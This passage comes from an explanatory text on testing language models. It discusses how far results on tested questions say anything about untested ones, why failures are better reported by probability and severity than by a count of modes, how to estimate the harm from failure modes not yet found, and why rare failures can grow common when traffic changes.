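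For language models, L may be too large for the condition to be useful. Haiku gives a false "No" on every attempt when 2+5 is written without brackets, and on none when brackets are added. If the two versions of the question are 0.01 apart by some distance measure, L is at least 100. To guarantee that untested questions fail at most ten percentage points more often than tested ones, a tester would then need a tested question within 0.001 of every possible one.

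The worst case can also improve less than the failure rate. Shihab and Afrin retrained the Qwen model and attacked it again. The attacks succeeded on two to four of 54 problems, down from eight, and the largest increase in score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212.

### Reporting probability and severity instead of a count

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue for reporting a probability, because ten defects in an obscure menu are likely to affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Adding severity gives the expected harm per query, which is the total severity of all failures divided by the number of queries. Splitting a mode in two changes the number of modes but not the expected harm, so the 500 failures in the earlier example cause the same harm whether they are grouped into 40 modes or 90.

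Severity can change which gaps matter most. Pal and colleagues include a weight for risk in one version of their measure. In an illustration that required 150 examples of each activity, walking down stairs had 144 and falling forwards had 122, so both were blind spots. Falls had fewer examples but contributed more to the weighted total, because their weight was 1.0 and the weight for stairs was 0.6.

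To estimate the expected harm from modes not yet found, a tester can add up the severities of the singletons and divide by n, by the same reasoning as the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose 11 of the 12 singletons have a severity of 1 and the other has a severity of 100. The estimate is then 111/500, or 0.22 per failure. Without the one severe case, it would be 0.02. The estimate is therefore least reliable for rare, severe failures, which are the ones a developer most needs it for.

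A low probability can also mislead because it depends on current traffic. Suppose a condition matches one query in 100,000 and the model fails on 30% of those queries, so the failure affects three queries in a million. If the developer launches a forecasting product in which 5% of queries match, the failure affects 1.5% of that product's queries, which is 5,000 times the original rate. An attacker who knows the condition can make every query match it.

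This is a good reason to keep rare modes on record, but not to rely on their number. If the record gives each mode's failure rate and severity separately from its support, the new product's team can substitute its own traffic and recalculate the risk. The failure rate may need checking too, since the new users could write different kinds of queries that match the same condition. The team can't recalculate the risk from modes that nobody has found. An unseen mass of 2.4% in last month's traffic doesn't apply to the new product, so the team needs a fresh random sample of its own users' queries.
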